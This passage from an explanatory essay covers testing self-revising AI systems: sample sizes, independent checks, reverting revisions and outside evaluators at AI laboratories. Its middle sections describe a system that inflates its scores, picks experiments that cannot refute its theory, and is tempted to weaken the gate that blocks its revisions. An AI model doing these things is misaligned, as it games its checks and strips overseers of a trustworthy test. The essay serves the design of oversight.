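A compiler, a clock or a laboratory instrument can also be wrong, but its errors are largely unrelated to a language model's, so even a simple check is useful alongside a model's judgment. In the example, if running the program exposes half of the bad revisions that all three judges accept, the rate of bad acceptances falls from about 10% to 5%. Adding more similar judges could not lower it that far.

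### What if the test has to change too?

A flawed benchmark needs repair, and a system that acquires new abilities eventually needs new tests. If the system also helps to write those tests, it can gradually lose its independent check. Zenil and colleagues point out that, beyond inflating its scores, a system might choose experiments that could never refute its preferred theory, or stop representing the things that would count against it. They accept that evaluators may change, but only under constraints that the system isn't rewriting at the same time.

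Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that the guarantee from their gates holds only if the gates stay fixed or every change to them preserves the same capacity limit. Otherwise the system has an incentive to weaken the rule that blocks its revisions. A second gate could protect the first, but it would need protection too. Wang and colleagues don't claim to solve this regress, but they suggest making the gate impossible to change or putting it under outside control.

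Testers can at least avoid changing the system and the test in one step by running the old and new versions of the system on both the old and new tests. Suppose the new version rises from 50% to 51% on the old test but from 50% to 70% on a new test it helped to write. The new test may measure an ability that the old one missed, or it may favour the new version. To find out which, someone else has to examine the new test, ideally by checking whether success on it predicts success at work that neither the system nor its developers chose.

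### What does explicit structure add to a test?

None of the statistical methods requires the revision to be readable, but readability helps testers find a problem with fewer trials or work out what went wrong.

| Check | Revised code | Revised weights |
|---|---|---|
| Compare both versions on the same fresh tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Return to the previous version | Yes | Yes, from a saved copy |
| Test the changed part alone | Often | For separate parts, such as small adapters |
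| See in advance which tasks it could affect | Often | Rarely |
| Test a prediction about its effects | Yes | Yes, if someone makes one |

Developers can run unit tests, which check one part of a program on its own. They can also compare the old and new code line by line to see which tasks the revision could affect. Suppose an agent uses a search tool on 10% of tasks, and a revision to the tool raises success on those tasks from 50% to 70%. The overall score rises by only two percentage points, and detecting that increase takes about 9,800 tasks per version. If testers use the agent's earlier records to select tasks that need the tool, about 90 tasks per version are enough. Finding those tasks requires looking through about 900 records, but reading a record takes much less work than running the agent.

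Testers can limit themselves to the tasks that use a revised tool only if the revision doesn't affect other tasks. A new tool description in the model's prompt could affect all of them, so testers also need to run a smaller sample of tasks that don't use the tool. After a weight update, testers can't narrow the tests this way unless the new weights are in an adapter that the system switches on only for certain tasks.

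Predictions about a revision can also reduce the testing needed. Suppose an agent runs out of time on 20% of tasks, and a developer predicts that a revision will halve this figure. If the agent solves half of the tasks it can now finish, its score rises by five points, say from 50% to 55%. Confirming the higher score takes about 1,560 tasks per version, but checking the time-out prediction takes only about 200. If the prediction fails, testers can reject the developer's explanation of how the revision helps early on. If it succeeds, they still need the larger test, because the revision may have made other tasks worse.

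A weight update can also come with this kind of prediction. Fan and colleagues could count how often the edited model's answers ran out of space, even though nobody could read the edit. So a falsifiable prediction requires an explicit statement about the revision, but the revision itself can be unreadable.

Code has a clearer advantage when testers find a fault late. Ren and colleagues note that scaffold changes are generally faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model. Suppose testers discover after 30 revisions that the twelfth was harmful. With code, they can often remove that revision and keep the 18 that followed, unless a later one depends on it. With weights, they can restore the eleventh version exactly but lose all the later training. They could instead subtract the twelfth update from the current weights, but the later updates were trained from weights that included it,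 so the result is effectively a new model that needs its own test.

### What outside evaluators can check

A laboratory can follow every statistical rule and still have reasons to prefer a good result. Outside readers usually see only the final score. Without the laboratory's records, they cannot tell whether a score of 66% on 60 tasks came from the only revision tried or from the best of 80.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that third-party evaluators work inside AI laboratories. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

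Evaluators with enough access could count the revisions a laboratory tried, check that nobody trained on the confirmation tasks, and look for changes to the grading program. They could also keep their own tests secret and run them on unreleased models. If a laboratory lets AI systems revise its training code, evaluators could restore an older version and repeat the comparison that justified a change.

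Evaluators are less independent if the laboratory pays them, chooses which records they see or can end their access, because it then has influence over the result. If they rely on the laboratory's model to read millions of lines of records, they would also share some of the model's errors. And they may not know how to test an ability that no earlier system had.

Independent evaluators can discourage rule-breaking without repeating every test. If one in 20 accepted revisions had passed an improper test, a random sample of 59 would include at least one such revision about 95% of the time. For this to work, the laboratory would have to keep complete records and let the evaluators draw the sample.
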